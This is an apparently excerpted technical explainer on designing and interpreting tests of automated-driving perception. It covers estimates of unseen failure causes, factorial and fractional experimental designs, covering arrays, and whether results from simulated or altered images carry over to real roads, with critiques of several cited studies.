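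Suppose a tester runs 10,000 scenes through such a test. About 100 should fall below a probability of 1% by chance. If 340 do, the known conditions don't explain about 240 of them. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* attributes such an excess to a triggering condition. Experts look through the flagged scenes for a candidate, add it to the diagram and repeat the test. A poorly drawn diagram could also produce an excess, so the candidate still needs to be tested in an experiment.

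Some useful scenes occur only during customers' driving. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) gives emergency reactions and unexpected driver takeovers as examples, and notes that sensors, storage, bandwidth and privacy limit what a manufacturer can collect. A takeover appears in the log, but if a car fails to detect a pedestrian and happens to pass her safely, the log may show nothing unusual unless another sensor detected her.

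### Estimating what remains unseen

These methods lengthen the list of known causes without showing how much is still missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good faced a similar problem in the 1940s while working on the German Enigma ciphers, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012). Their method, the Good-Turing estimate, estimates the probability that the next observation will belong to an unseen category as f₁/n, where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once.

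Suppose engineers sort 200 perception failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Low sun | 71 |
| Spray | 52 |
| Dark clothing at night | 38 |
| Partly hidden by a parked car | 21 |
| Reflection in a shop window | 7 |
| Umbrella | 3 |
| Eight other causes, once each | 8 |

The estimate is 8/200, or 4%, so about one future failure in 25 should have a cause that isn't in the table. A failure picked at random from the 200 has a 4% chance of being the only example of its cause, in which case that cause would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199. The next failure should have a new cause about as often. If the 200 failures came from 100,000 encounters with pedestrians, unseen causes produce a failure in roughly 8 encounters per 100,000.

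Suppose the developers fix the four most common causes. That removes 182 of the 200 failures, but 8 of the remaining 18 have a cause seen only once, so the estimated share of future failures with a new cause rises to 44%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if many rare causes together make up a large share of the risk, finding enough of them may be too expensive.

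The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort the failures. If they group the eight single cases as "odd appearance", f₁ and the estimate both become zero, although nothing on the road has changed. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) found a related effect in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from body-worn motion sensors. When they split 14 activities into 44 and then 78 finer states, more of the data fell into states with too few examples.

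*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many scenes a dataset needs before it probably contains every category above a given frequency. If a category makes up a thousandth of all scenes, the dataset needs 2,995 scenes for 95% confidence that the category appears, the same number as in the zero-failure formula. It needs more scenes for the same confidence that all the categories appear.

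Good-Turing assumes that observations are independent and come from a single distribution, as *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) sets out. Forty similar failures from one foggy evening are not independent, and a changing environment changes the distribution. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw and many datasets lack. A detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. A count that ended before scooters arrived might have correctly put the unseen share near zero for the streets at the time. It could not have predicted failures involving scooters, because the argument about removing one failure works only if the next failure comes from the same mix as the last 200. A summer count has the same problem in winter, and a software update can suddenly change the mix by introducing new causes of failure.

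## How is a controlled perception experiment designed?

A controlled experiment can test a suspicion raised by the failure records, for example that dark clothing delays detection. The tester dresses a dummy in a dark coat and then a light one, by day and by night, and keeps everything else the same.

A controlled perception experiment starts with a hypothesis that the results could contradict. An example is "At night, a dark coat shortens the distance at which the car first detects a pedestrian by at least 10 metres", which specifies a factor, a condition, a measured quantity and a size. "Dark clothing is a problem" is too vague. Testers should write the hypothesis down before the first run, so that they can't pick out a chance result afterwards.

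### Choosing what to measure

The response is the quantity the tester measures in each run. Researchers usually compare detectors by average precision, which combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds into one score. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

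Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, point out that such scores measure average similarity to a reference dataset without accounting for safety. In an invented example, two detectors are tested on 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of whom are in the car's braking path. Detector A misses 60 pedestrians, 2 of them in the path. Detector B misses 40, 12 of them in the path. B has the better recall, 96% against 94%, but it misses 24% of the people the car could hit, while A misses 4%.

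The planning KL-divergence, a measure that Hoss and colleagues describe, compares what the car's planning software would do given the detected objects with what it would do given the true ones. When researchers used it to rank the entries in a public detection contest, the ranking differed significantly from the ranking by average precision.

The results also depend on the rule for counting an object as found. Some benchmarks accept a detection up to 2 metres from the object's true position. Under that rule, a pedestrian reported 1.4 metres from where she stands counts as found, although that error would violate the 1-metre requirement used earlier.

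A response closer to harm is the distance at which the car first detects the object correctly, compared with the distance it needs to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calculate the stopping distance in metres as

d = vr/3.6 + v²/(250f)

where v is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction, a car needs 25.8 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). A car that detects a stop sign at 40 metres can therefore stop comfortably in the dry, but not in the wet. The wet figure assumes a very slippery road. With f = 0.5, which is still within the range the study gives for wet or icy asphalt, the car needs only 32 metres. Rain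 can also shorten the detection distance, so it can reduce the safety margin in two ways.

BMW used detection distance as the response for each of its sensors. Werling and colleagues recorded it in metres rather than as pass or fail, because a slightly late detection may still prevent a crash or make it less severe. Pass/fail results also take more runs to reveal a difference between conditions. Suppose a car detects pedestrians at 70 metres on average in dry weather and at 64 metres in rain, with a standard deviation of 6 metres in both, and has to detect them by 50 metres. If the distances follow a bell curve, it fails in 0.04% of dry runs and 1% of wet ones. With 50 runs in each condition, there is a 60% chance that the tester sees no failures. The difference between the two averages, however, is five times its standard error and would be obvious. Estimating a failure probability from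 the average distances does depend on the assumed bell curve, which may be wrong for the rare late detections that matter most.

Some runs end without any detection. If the tester leaves them out because they have no distance to record, the average detection distance improves as the network gets worse. The tester should count these runs as a distance of zero or analyse them separately. The tester also needs to count false alarms, because a detector that reports pedestrians everywhere would have long detection distances. According to Hoss and colleagues, UL 4600, a voluntary American safety standard for autonomous products, calls for both missed objects and false detections to be considered.

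### Levels, order and blocks

BMW's engineers ask sensor specialists for every factor that might affect the response and take each factor's range from the operational design domain (ODD). They then check that each planned combination of values is possible, which rules out rain in a tunnel, for example, and that the crew can drive it safely. On the test track, they record the raw sensor data and the true positions of the objects. When the software changes, they can test the new version on the same recordings without driving again.

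A level can be hard to set. A rain rig may deliver its nominal intensity at one point but much less between the car and the dummy, so *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) evaluates artificial rain along the sensor's path.

Some conditions change during an experiment without anyone setting them, such as the position of the sun, the dirt on the lens and the temperature of the sensors. If the crew drives all the dry runs in the morning and all the wet ones in the afternoon, the comparison mixes the effect of rain with that of everything else that changed over the day. Putting the runs in random order, called randomisation, makes such changes unlikely to coincide with changes in any one factor. NIST's *Completely randomized designs*, part of an engineering handbook, suggests that drawing slips of paper is enough, though most people use a computer.

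Blocking deals with disturbances the tester knows about. A block is a group of runs made under similar circumstances, such as on the same day. If each day includes every combination once, differences between days cancel out of the comparisons. The handbook's rule is to block where possible and randomize otherwise.

Full randomisation is often impractical on a test track because it would mean switching a rain rig on and off between runs. Werling and colleagues therefore allow for set-up times when they order the runs. A crew might drive two wet sessions and two dry ones, with the other factors in random order within each session. This split-plot design estimates the effects of clothing or speed well but the effect of rain poorly, because rain changes only between sessions. If sessions differ from each other by a standard deviation of 4 metres for reasons unrelated to rain, the standard error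 for the effect of rain is at least 4 metres, however many runs each session contains.

### Why a thousand frames are not a thousand runs

Replication means repeating a combination of factor levels in separate runs. It reduces the standard error and shows how much the response varies when those levels stay the same.

Frames from one video add much less information than separate runs, as noted earlier, because a network that misses the dummy in one frame will probably miss it in the next. When m frames from each run have a correlation of ρ, n frames in total carry about as much information as

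n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten runs of 300 frames and a correlation of 0.9, 3,000 frames are worth about 11. A tester who treats all 3,000 as independent will report a standard error about 16 times too small. The simplest remedy is to take one value from each run, as BMW does with detection distance.

Replaying a recording through the software doesn't create a replicate, because the recording contains no new variation in the world. Replaying is very useful for comparing two software versions, though, because both receive exactly the same data. If all the runs use a single dark coat, they measure the effect of that coat, so the tester has to vary the coats to learn about dark clothing in general.

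### One factor at a time, or all together

A factorial design varies several factors together by testing every combination of their levels. *Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility* (Gunter, 2018) explains that the statistician Ronald Fisher showed in the 1920s why varying factors together is usually better than changing one at a time, as many people are taught to do.

In BMW's example of the two approaches, a vehicle partly blocks the lane. The response is the distance at which one sensor detects the vehicle, and each of the four factors has two levels.

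| Factor | Low (−1) | High (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁: sideways offset of the blocking vehicle | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| x₂: angle of the blocking vehicle | 0° | 30° |
| x₃: speed of the approaching car | 8 m/s | 17 m/s |
| x₄: rain | 0 mm/h | 3 mm/h |

In the one-factor-at-a-time version, the team tests a baseline with everything low, then raises each factor in turn while the other three stay low. That makes 5 combinations, and with 20 runs each it takes 100 runs. To estimate the effect of rain, the team compares 20 wet runs with the 20 baseline runs. If σ is the standard deviation from run to run, the standard error of the difference is

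σ √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.32σ

The factorial version has 2⁴ = 16 combinations with 6 runs each, or 96 runs. Half of them are wet and half are dry, and the other factors are balanced across the two halves. The standard error is now

σ √(1/48 + 1/48) = 0.20σ

The improvement comes from using every run in all four comparisons. The one-factor-at-a-time team used its rain runs only to study rain, and would need 240 runs to reach the same precision.

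The larger advantage is that the team can see interactions. Werling and colleagues didn't drive these runs. They generated the data from a formula, so the right answer is known:

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + ε

Here ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over the offset, the formula gives these responses:

| | Slow car | Fast car |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking vehicle straight | 0 | 10 |
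| Blocking vehicle at 30° | 0 | 2 |

(The numbers don't describe a real sensor. They make the detection distance grow with speed, although the sensor specialists in the example expected the opposite.)

The one-factor-at-a-time team turns the blocking vehicle only while the car is slow. The response stays at 0, so the team concludes that the angle doesn't matter. It then raises the speed with the blocking vehicle straight and finds a gain of 10. If it adds these results, it predicts a response of 10 for a fast car and an angled vehicle, but the true value is 2. If the team had started with every factor at its high level, it would have found that turning the vehicle lowers the response by 8, so the method's result depends on an arbitrary starting point.

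### Reading the results

The factorial team fits a regression model with a term for each factor and for each combination of factors:

y = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + (terms with three and four factors) + ε

The second sum runs over the six pairs of factors. Because the levels are −1 and +1, raising a factor from low to high changes the response by twice its coefficient. The angle and speed interact, meaning that the effect of the angle depends on the speed. For the angle, the change is 2(β₂ + β₂₃x₃), which is 0 when the car is slow and −8 when it is fast.

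The team then computes a 95% confidence interval for each coefficient. In BMW's example, the factorial design reveals the effects of offset, angle and speed, as well as the interaction between angle and speed, while the one-factor-at-a-time design reveals only the effects of offset and speed.

Neither design showed an effect of rain, which is correct because the formula contains none. With a real sensor, an interval that includes zero wouldn't prove that rain has no effect. If σ were 6 metres, the 95% interval for a factor's effect would extend about 2.4 metres either way, and the team could easily miss an effect of 2 metres. The result would also apply only to rain of up to 3 mm/h. Two levels cannot reveal a curve, so a tester who suspects a sudden drop in performance at some intensity needs at least one level in between.

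The full model has 15 coefficients besides the average. If none of the factors had any effect, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one coefficient's interval excluded zero.

### Running a fraction of the combinations

Ten factors with only two levels each have 1,024 combinations, too many to run on a test track. BMW's screening step is therefore a smaller, cheaper experiment. It relies on sparsity of effects, the common observation that a few factors and simple interactions cause most of the variation in a response.

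Werling and colleagues have experts look at plots as well as statistics before dropping a factor, and the experts keep it if they are in doubt. They also keep a weak factor if it affects several sensors, because a factor like spray can make those sensors fail together.

A fractional factorial design contains only some of the combinations, chosen so that each factor is still at each level in half of the runs. To fit five factors into 8 runs, a tester can write out all 8 combinations of factors A, B and C, then set D to the product of A and B and E to the product of A and C. In this invented experiment, A is night, B is rain, C is a pedestrian coming from the left, D is a dark coat and E is a bag.

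| Run | A: night | B: rain | C: from left | D: dark coat | E: bag | Detection distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 70 m |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No | No | 60 m |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 65 m |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 35 m |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 70 m |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 60 m |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 65 m |
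| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 35 m |

The dummy wore the dark coat only on dry days and wet nights, so the design cannot distinguish the effect of the coat from the interaction of night and rain. The distances here depend only on night and rain, with rain shortening them by 5 metres by day and 25 metres at night. Yet the average distance is 52.5 metres with the coat and 62.5 metres without it, and this 10-metre difference comes entirely from the interaction.

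Statisticians call such effects confounded. The mixing can also hide a real effect, if an interaction of similar size points in the opposite direction.

A tester can work out the confounding before driving any runs. Multiplying any column by itself gives a column of ones, written I. Since D = AB, multiplying both sides by D gives I = ABD. Similarly, E = AC gives I = ACE. Multiplying these two gives I = BCDE. The design's resolution is the length of the shortest of these "words", written as a Roman numeral. The shortest words here have three letters, so the design has Resolution III.

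| Resolution | What the design can separate |
|---|---|
| III | Main effects from each other, but not from two-factor interactions |
| IV | Main effects from two-factor interactions, but not all two-factor interactions from each other |
| V | Main effects and two-factor interactions from each other |

A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the levels of the others. A design with four factors in 8 runs can have Resolution IV. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an example in which the main effects are free of two-factor interactions, but the interaction AB shares one estimate with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. A design with five factors in 16 runs has Resolution V if the tester sets E = ABCD.

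After a Resolution III experiment, the tester can also repeat the 8 runs with every level reversed. In the invented case, the coat then seems to add 10 metres, and averaging −10 and +10 gives the correct answer, zero. This takes 16 runs in total, so the tester saves half of the 32 runs instead of three quarters.

Plackett-Burman designs are another option for screening. Gunter uses one to study six factors in 12 runs, and warns that designs with so few runs always carry a risk of misleading results.

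### Covering arrays

Software testers often care more about whether any combination of settings makes a program fail than about how large each effect is. A covering array is a list of runs in which every combination of t levels from different factors occurs at least once, so t = 2 covers every pair. For BMW's four factors, five runs are enough. One run sets every factor low, and each of the other four sets a different factor low and the rest high. The savings grow quickly with the number of factors, and ten two-level factors need only six runs.

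Slides from NIST (2016) explain why this suits software. Programs have many settings, the result is usually pass or fail, and combinations of settings matter because they make the program take different paths through its code. If a path contains an error, one run is often enough to find it.

Chance plays a larger part with a perception system. If a pair of levels causes a 10% failure rate, a single run with that pair passes 90% of the time. Covering every pair once therefore doesn't show that every pair is safe, and it gives hardly any information about p(s).

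A failure is also hard to attribute. Suppose the sensor misses the blocking vehicle in the one run of the five-run array where only the offset is low. No other run combines a low offset with a large angle, high speed or rain, so any of these three pairs could be responsible, as could a combination of three or four factors, or chance. Covering arrays don't generally balance the levels as factorial designs do, so they are poorly suited to estimating effects and interactions.

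Covering arrays can also miss combinations of more than t factors. The Tempe crash involved darkness, a bicycle and a crossing away from a crosswalk, and a test set that covers every pair may never combine all three. Kacker (2013), in *Combinatorial (t-way) testing for software*, reports that testing pairs was not enough in some cases, based on studies of real software failures, and describes free tools that cover larger combinations. For perception, covering arrays work best as a check on coverage and as a way to find gross faults with few runs, followed by repeated runs of any combinations that look suspicious.

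### An experiment on generated images

Computer-generated images make factorial experiments much easier to run, because software can change one factor and keep everything else identical. However, the results may not hold for real images.

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes generating images using a fractional factorial design, finding which factors affect a network's errors, and adding training images that address them. Sarkar gives an 8-run example for five factors, labels it Resolution IV, and says it leaves the main effects unconfounded.

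That label is wrong because the example sets D = AB and E = AC, as in the dark-coat experiment above, which gives the design Resolution III. *Tables of 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs*, from a standard textbook, gives the same two rules for five factors in 8 runs, classes the design as Resolution III and lists no clear effects. Each factor shares its estimate with at least one interaction (A with BD and CE, B with AD, C with AE, D with AB, and E with AC), so anyone who followed the example could blame the wrong factor.

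The mistake doesn't affect the published results, because Sarkar didn't use the 8-run design to produce them. The experiments used balanced sets of 5,000 and 400 images, which have more statistical power. The paper therefore provides no evidence that a handful of designed images would be enough.

Sarkar uses the task loss on each image as the response variable. The task loss is the error score that the model is trained to reduce. For each factor, an analysis of variance compares the average loss across levels and gives a number F, the variation between levels divided by the variation within them. F is close to 1 if the factor has no effect.

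Sarkar applies the Holm correction to allow for testing five factors at once. Each factor's p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the factor had no effect. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. The smallest must be below 0.05/5 = 0.01, the next below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and so on up to 0.05. The tester stops at the first p-value that fails.

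In the main experiment, a network learned to distinguish squares, ellipses and hearts. Sarkar planted two faults in its training images. All the squares were on the left, the ellipses in the middle and the hearts on the right, and the images contained only 5 of the 40 possible orientations. The network classified every training image correctly, but only 49.9% of the images in a balanced test set.

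| Factor | Levels | F | Planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | 219.7 | (what the network should recognise) |
| Orientation | 40 | 45.9 | Yes |
| Size | 6 | 5.8 | No |
| Horizontal position | 32 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Vertical position | 32 | 1.5 | No |

All five factors were significant after the correction, and Sarkar concludes that the method found both faults. It certainly found the orientation fault, but the evidence for the position fault is much weaker. Under the paper's rule, any irrelevant factor with a significant effect counts as a shortcut unless the training data lacked some of its levels, so size and vertical position should count as shortcuts too. The method therefore flagged all four irrelevant factors, although Sarkar had planted faults in only two.

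The F values also imply that horizontal position explains only about 1.3% of the variation in loss, and chance alone would produce about half of that. This is surprisingly little for a perfect shortcut, probably because position interacts with shape. A network that relied only on position would classify every shape on the left as a square. In the balanced test set, a third of the shapes on the left are squares, so it would be correct a third of the time there, and likewise in the middle and on the right. Its average loss would be about the same in all three positions, so an analysis of one factor at a time would find almost nothing. The shortcut would be obvious from the interaction of shape and position. Sarkar didn't test that interaction, but does say that settings with strong interactions may need a more complex analysis.

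Retraining with images chosen to address the two faults raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. Retraining with the same number of randomly chosen images raised it to 82.4% in one version and 85.1% in another. Sarkar presents the random images as an ideal reference because they come from the full balanced set, but anyone who controls an image generator can draw images at random. The diagnosis helps explain why the network fails, but the experiment doesn't show that using it makes retraining more efficient.

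In another experiment, a network outlined objects in simple artificial scenes. The analysis correctly identified background complexity as the network's largest weakness (F = 89.8). Sarkar then retrained the network with extra scenes and a penalty for reacting to the background or other chosen factors. The F value for the background fell to 9.8, but the value for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar suggests that the network had become more sensitive to other factors.

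That may be true, but F is a ratio and doesn't measure how much a factor harms performance. The retrained network's outlines overlapped almost perfectly with the true ones, scoring 0.998 out of 1. When almost no error is left, small but consistent differences between camera angles can produce a very large F. To judge whether camera angle had become a problem, a tester would need the average overlap at each angle and, for a car, the effect of the remaining errors on its stopping distance.

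## Do results from simulated or altered images hold on the road?

Researchers who want to vary more conditions than a test track allows often use altered or simulated images, as Sarkar did. They then need separate evidence that the results apply to real streets.

### Four ways to set a condition

To find out how fog affects a detector, a tester can lay a fog filter over recorded images, render a foggy scene in a simulator, have a generative model redraw a clear scene as foggy, or drive through artificial fog.

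| Method | What the tester controls | What stays uncontrolled | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a recorded image | The exact change to the pixels, with the scene held constant | Whether the change resembles real weather | Usually milliseconds of computing |
| Rendering in a simulator | Every object, the light and the weather settings | How the simulated surfaces, weather and camera differ from real ones | Computing time, sometimes less than the drive itself would take |
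| Editing with a generative model | The layout or description given to the model | What else the model changes | More computing, after expensive training |
| Staging on a track or in a weather chamber | Dummies, positions, speeds and, roughly, the artificial weather | Sun and wind on a track, and how evenly the rain or fog spreads | A car, a crew, real time and set-up |

A filter is easy to apply and exactly repeatable, but it usually doesn't use information about distance. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If fog halves the contrast of a car at 50 metres, it reduces the contrast of a similar car at 100 metres to a quarter. A filter applied uniformly to the image would halve the contrast of both cars.

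A simulator provides the distances, but its makers simplify other things. Vassilev and colleagues at NIST used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and list some of its faults. Its images aren't photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its pictures stay sharp at speeds that would blur a real camera's. Girard-Satabin and colleagues want to prove mathematically that a network is right for every condition a simulator accepts. That proof would cover only the images the simulator can produce, and so only pedestrians who look like the simulator's.

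Generative models produce more realistic images, but they can change things the tester wanted to keep. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to turn simulator images into realistic street scenes. One variant kept the overall layout but lost thin structures such as lane markings, so a tester using its images would blame a lane detector for failing to detect lines that were no longer there. Training their final version took 90,000 steps on eight graphics processors.

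On a track, real sensors record real objects, so nobody has to assume that the images are realistic, but the weather is still artificial. A weather chamber, a hall where machines make rain or fog, keeps out sun and wind, but its length limits how far away the dummy can stand. Real tests also take more effort than simulated ones, as shown by the NIST study, which covers 2,028 simulated scenarios and reports two real drives.

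### Altered images in two simulators

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected 38 kinds of image alteration from earlier work and tested 32 of them, including noise, blur, fog, snow and changes of colour. They dropped generative edits as unrealistic or unsuited to general driving scenes. They increased the strength of each alteration until they could no longer understand the picture, then divided the range below that point into five steps. Testers can apply such filters to recorded images, but this study used only images from simulators.

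In one experiment, a network called SegFormer labelled every pixel of a computer-generated street scene as road, vehicle and so on. Its score was intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true regions share divided by the total area they cover. SegFormer scored 0.66 on clear images. With the fog filter, it scored 0.67 at the mildest strength, 0.29 at the strongest and 0.56 on average. It scored 0.365 when the graphics engine drew fog in the same scene. The filter can therefore produce the same score as the rendered fog at some strength, but a tester with only the filter wouldn't know which strength to choose.

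In the other experiment, a network called DAVE-2 steered a car and set its speed in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. The car drove ten roads with each alteration at five different strengths, or 50 drives per alteration in each simulator. The table shows the share of drives the car completed for some of the alterations.

| Alteration | Udacity | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
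| Zigzag lines | 100% | 100% |
| Higher contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Enlarged or reduced image | 70% | 46% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 30% | 96% |

Snow was among the most harmful alterations in Udacity and nearly harmless in Donkey Car. The rank correlation between the two simulators, calculated from the published success rates for all the alterations, is about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. That is weak for two simulators that both run on the Unity game engine. Some of the difference may come from the networks, because Lambertenghi and colleagues trained DAVE-2 separately in each simulator. Even so, we can't assume that the order of conditions in one simulator will hold in another.

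Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained SegFormer on altered images. Its score rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in rendered fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rendered rain. It also rose in clear weather, from 0.663 to 0.718, so part of the gain probably came from the extra street scene used for retraining. The larger gains in fog and rain suggest that the filters have something in common with rendered weather, but it is not yet known whether they have as much in common with real weather.

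### Stop signs and five detectors

The NIST study simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. Vassilev and colleagues varied cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles at three levels each and combined them with four degrees of occlusion, giving 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4). Another 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and other obstacles, including trees, bushes, graffiti and altered signs.

The researchers averaged five detectors' confidence scores for the sign at each distance. They counted detection as safe if the average reached 0.75 while the car was more than 25.55 metres from the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road.

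Of the weather settings, fog and a low sun had the largest effects, but occlusion alone could cause a failure. In clear weather, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the average was near zero at the stopping distance and didn't pass 0.75 until the car was 13.55 metres away. On a rainy night with the same ambulance, it rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres and then fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres. In bright daylight, altering the sign's colour, contrast and texture lowered the average to 0.40 at the stopping distance.

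Vassilev and colleagues use the standard deviation of the five scores as a measure of how fragile perception is in each scenario. The idea is that detectors disagree when a scene is hard. But they can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose that each detector either reports the sign with a confidence of 1 or misses it with a score of 0. If k of the five detect it, the standard deviation is

√((k/5)(1 − k/5))

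| Detectors that find the sign | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0 |

As the scene gets harder, disagreement among the five detectors rises and then falls. It tracks error only while most of them still find the sign. The standard deviation is zero when all five miss the sign, just as it is when all five find it.

This happened on one of the two real drives, when a person stood in front of the sign and hid part of it while the test car approached at 25 mph. At the 19-metre stopping distance, all five detectors missed the sign and their scores hardly differed. The detectors had all been trained on the same collection of photographs, which makes them more likely to miss the same things.

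Vassilev and colleagues recognise this problem and treat a low average with a low standard deviation as a sign of systemic failure. That works in a test, where the tester knows there is a stop sign. In ordinary driving, five detectors that all miss a sign give the same output as they would for an empty roadside.

The simulator records where the sign is, so a tester could check whether the detectors found it in time in each scenario and correlate the result with their disagreement. The study mostly relies on selected cases instead. Its heat map for fog and low sun shows the standard deviation for only one detector, YOLOv8, so the map presumably shows how much that detector's confidence varied between scenarios, not disagreement between detectors. Another case describes severe glare from a simulated sun placed 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun would cause no glare.

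On the other real drive, at 10 mph, the average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres and then recovered. The two drives show that late detection and sudden losses of confidence also happen outside the simulator. One drive at each speed is too few to tell whether fog matters more than rain on a real road, or how often the detectors fail there.

### A real car in a simulated street

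Does a perception error measured on a computer predict what a car will do? In *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024) put a Toyota RAV4 on rollers that let it drive and steer in place. They fed images from the CARLA driving simulator to Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, which controlled the car. The car's measured speed and steering then determined how its virtual copy moved in the simulated street. Engineers call this vehicle-in-the-loop simulation.

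The simpler version, model-in-the-loop simulation, had no car to control. The researchers moved the camera along a fixed path and recorded only the perception model's estimates. They then compared the two versions in nine combinations of weather, light and type of vehicle ahead, with five runs each.

In the main test, the car approached a stationary vehicle at up to 30 mph. The researchers divided the perception model's estimate of the distance by the true distance, so a ratio above 1 meant the model placed the vehicle too far away. The real car tended to come closer to a collision in conditions where simulated or altered images had given a higher ratio, with a correlation of −0.90 between the ratio and the shortest time to collision. When the car followed a moving vehicle, the correlations were −0.87 for following distance and 0.93 for position in the lane, each over eight conditions.

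These correlations are strong but come from few points. With nine points, a 95% confidence interval for −0.90 runs from about −0.98 to −0.59. More importantly for this question, CARLA supplied the images for both versions, so the study gives good evidence that perception errors affect the car's behaviour but doesn't test whether CARLA's rain affects perception as real rain does. The weather also changed only the images, so the car never had to brake on a wet surface.

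In another version, CARLA also simulated the car's physics. Those runs showed little sign of danger, although the real car on the rollers often hit the virtual vehicle or came close. Even with perfect images, a test could give the wrong result if it simulated the brakes inaccurately.

Surprisingly, Openpilot made its safest stops with the sun low ahead, while a black saloon car at night led to collisions. Beck and colleagues then did 95 simulator runs without the test car, using different amounts of fog. Fog had little effect up to about 40% of the simulator's maximum, and they estimated that crashes would become imminent above about 60%. They did not repeat these runs with the test car, so the 60% figure is a prediction.

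### Matched pairs of scenes

To test the images themselves, researchers need real and simulated versions of the same scene. They can record a street and build a copy of it, called a digital twin, in a simulator. The dataset *DrivIng* (2026) pairs a real route with a CARLA twin that has more than 1,200 buildings and 10,000 traffic signs. The twin represents each recorded vehicle with the library model closest to it in type and size.

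A digital twin can look right in most respects and still differ from the real scene in ways that affect a network's output. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports that its twins have a similarity of 91% for lanes and 89% for pedestrians, but only 50% for surrounding buildings. These scores measure how similar the scenes are, so a tester still has to run the perception system on both the real scene and its twin to find out whether it performs similarly.

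Lim and colleagues tested three detectors trained on real images. They ran them on real scenes recorded in two districts in South Korea, on renderings of the same scenes, and on renderings that a generative model had made more realistic. The scores are mean average precision, the average precision averaged over cars, buses and trucks.

| Detector | Real images | Renderings | Generated from renderings |
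|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The detectors' scores fell by about half on the renderings, and the generative model recovered only part of the loss. PETR was clearly the best detector on real images, but DETR3D scored higher on the generated ones, so a company that used generated images to choose between them would have picked the weaker detector on real images.

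Lim and colleagues point out that these scores combine two kinds of error. The simulated images look different from the real ones, and the simulated vehicles are not exactly where the real ones were. Even in the best version, the corners of the simulated vehicles' boxes were off by 0.565 metres on average.

The same images worked much better for training. A detector trained only on generated images scored 90% as high on real scenes as one trained on real images. The same type of detector, FCOS3D, kept only 61% of its score when trained on real images and tested on generated ones. A set of images can therefore work well for training without being suitable for testing.

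A system may give similar outputs on the real and generated versions of an image while relying on different parts of the scene. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, using 96 real images, ten image generators and three perception systems. For each image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the system's output by a set amount. They mapped where the pixels had to change most, which shows which parts of the image mattered most to the output, and compared the maps for the real and generated versions.

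Of the 2,880 combinations, 426 ranked high on visual similarity and matching output but had very different maps. For example, a system might steer by the lane edge in the real image and by a building in the generated one. That would be a reason to distrust the simulated result, because a new building could change the steering in the generated image but not in the real one.

The number 426 is less informative than it seems, because the rule ranks the combinations against each other and would flag some in almost any set. "Matching output" is also relative, since the baseline generator scored only 0.11 out of 1 for agreement on lane lines. A second way of drawing the maps put the generators in a different order for two of the three systems. The weak relationship between the measures of similarity is a more convincing result. The generator with the largest pixel errors had the best agreement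 on where the car could drive, 0.58 against 0.38 for the baseline. On two other simulated scenes, Safaei and colleagues found almost no correlation between matching outputs and matching maps.

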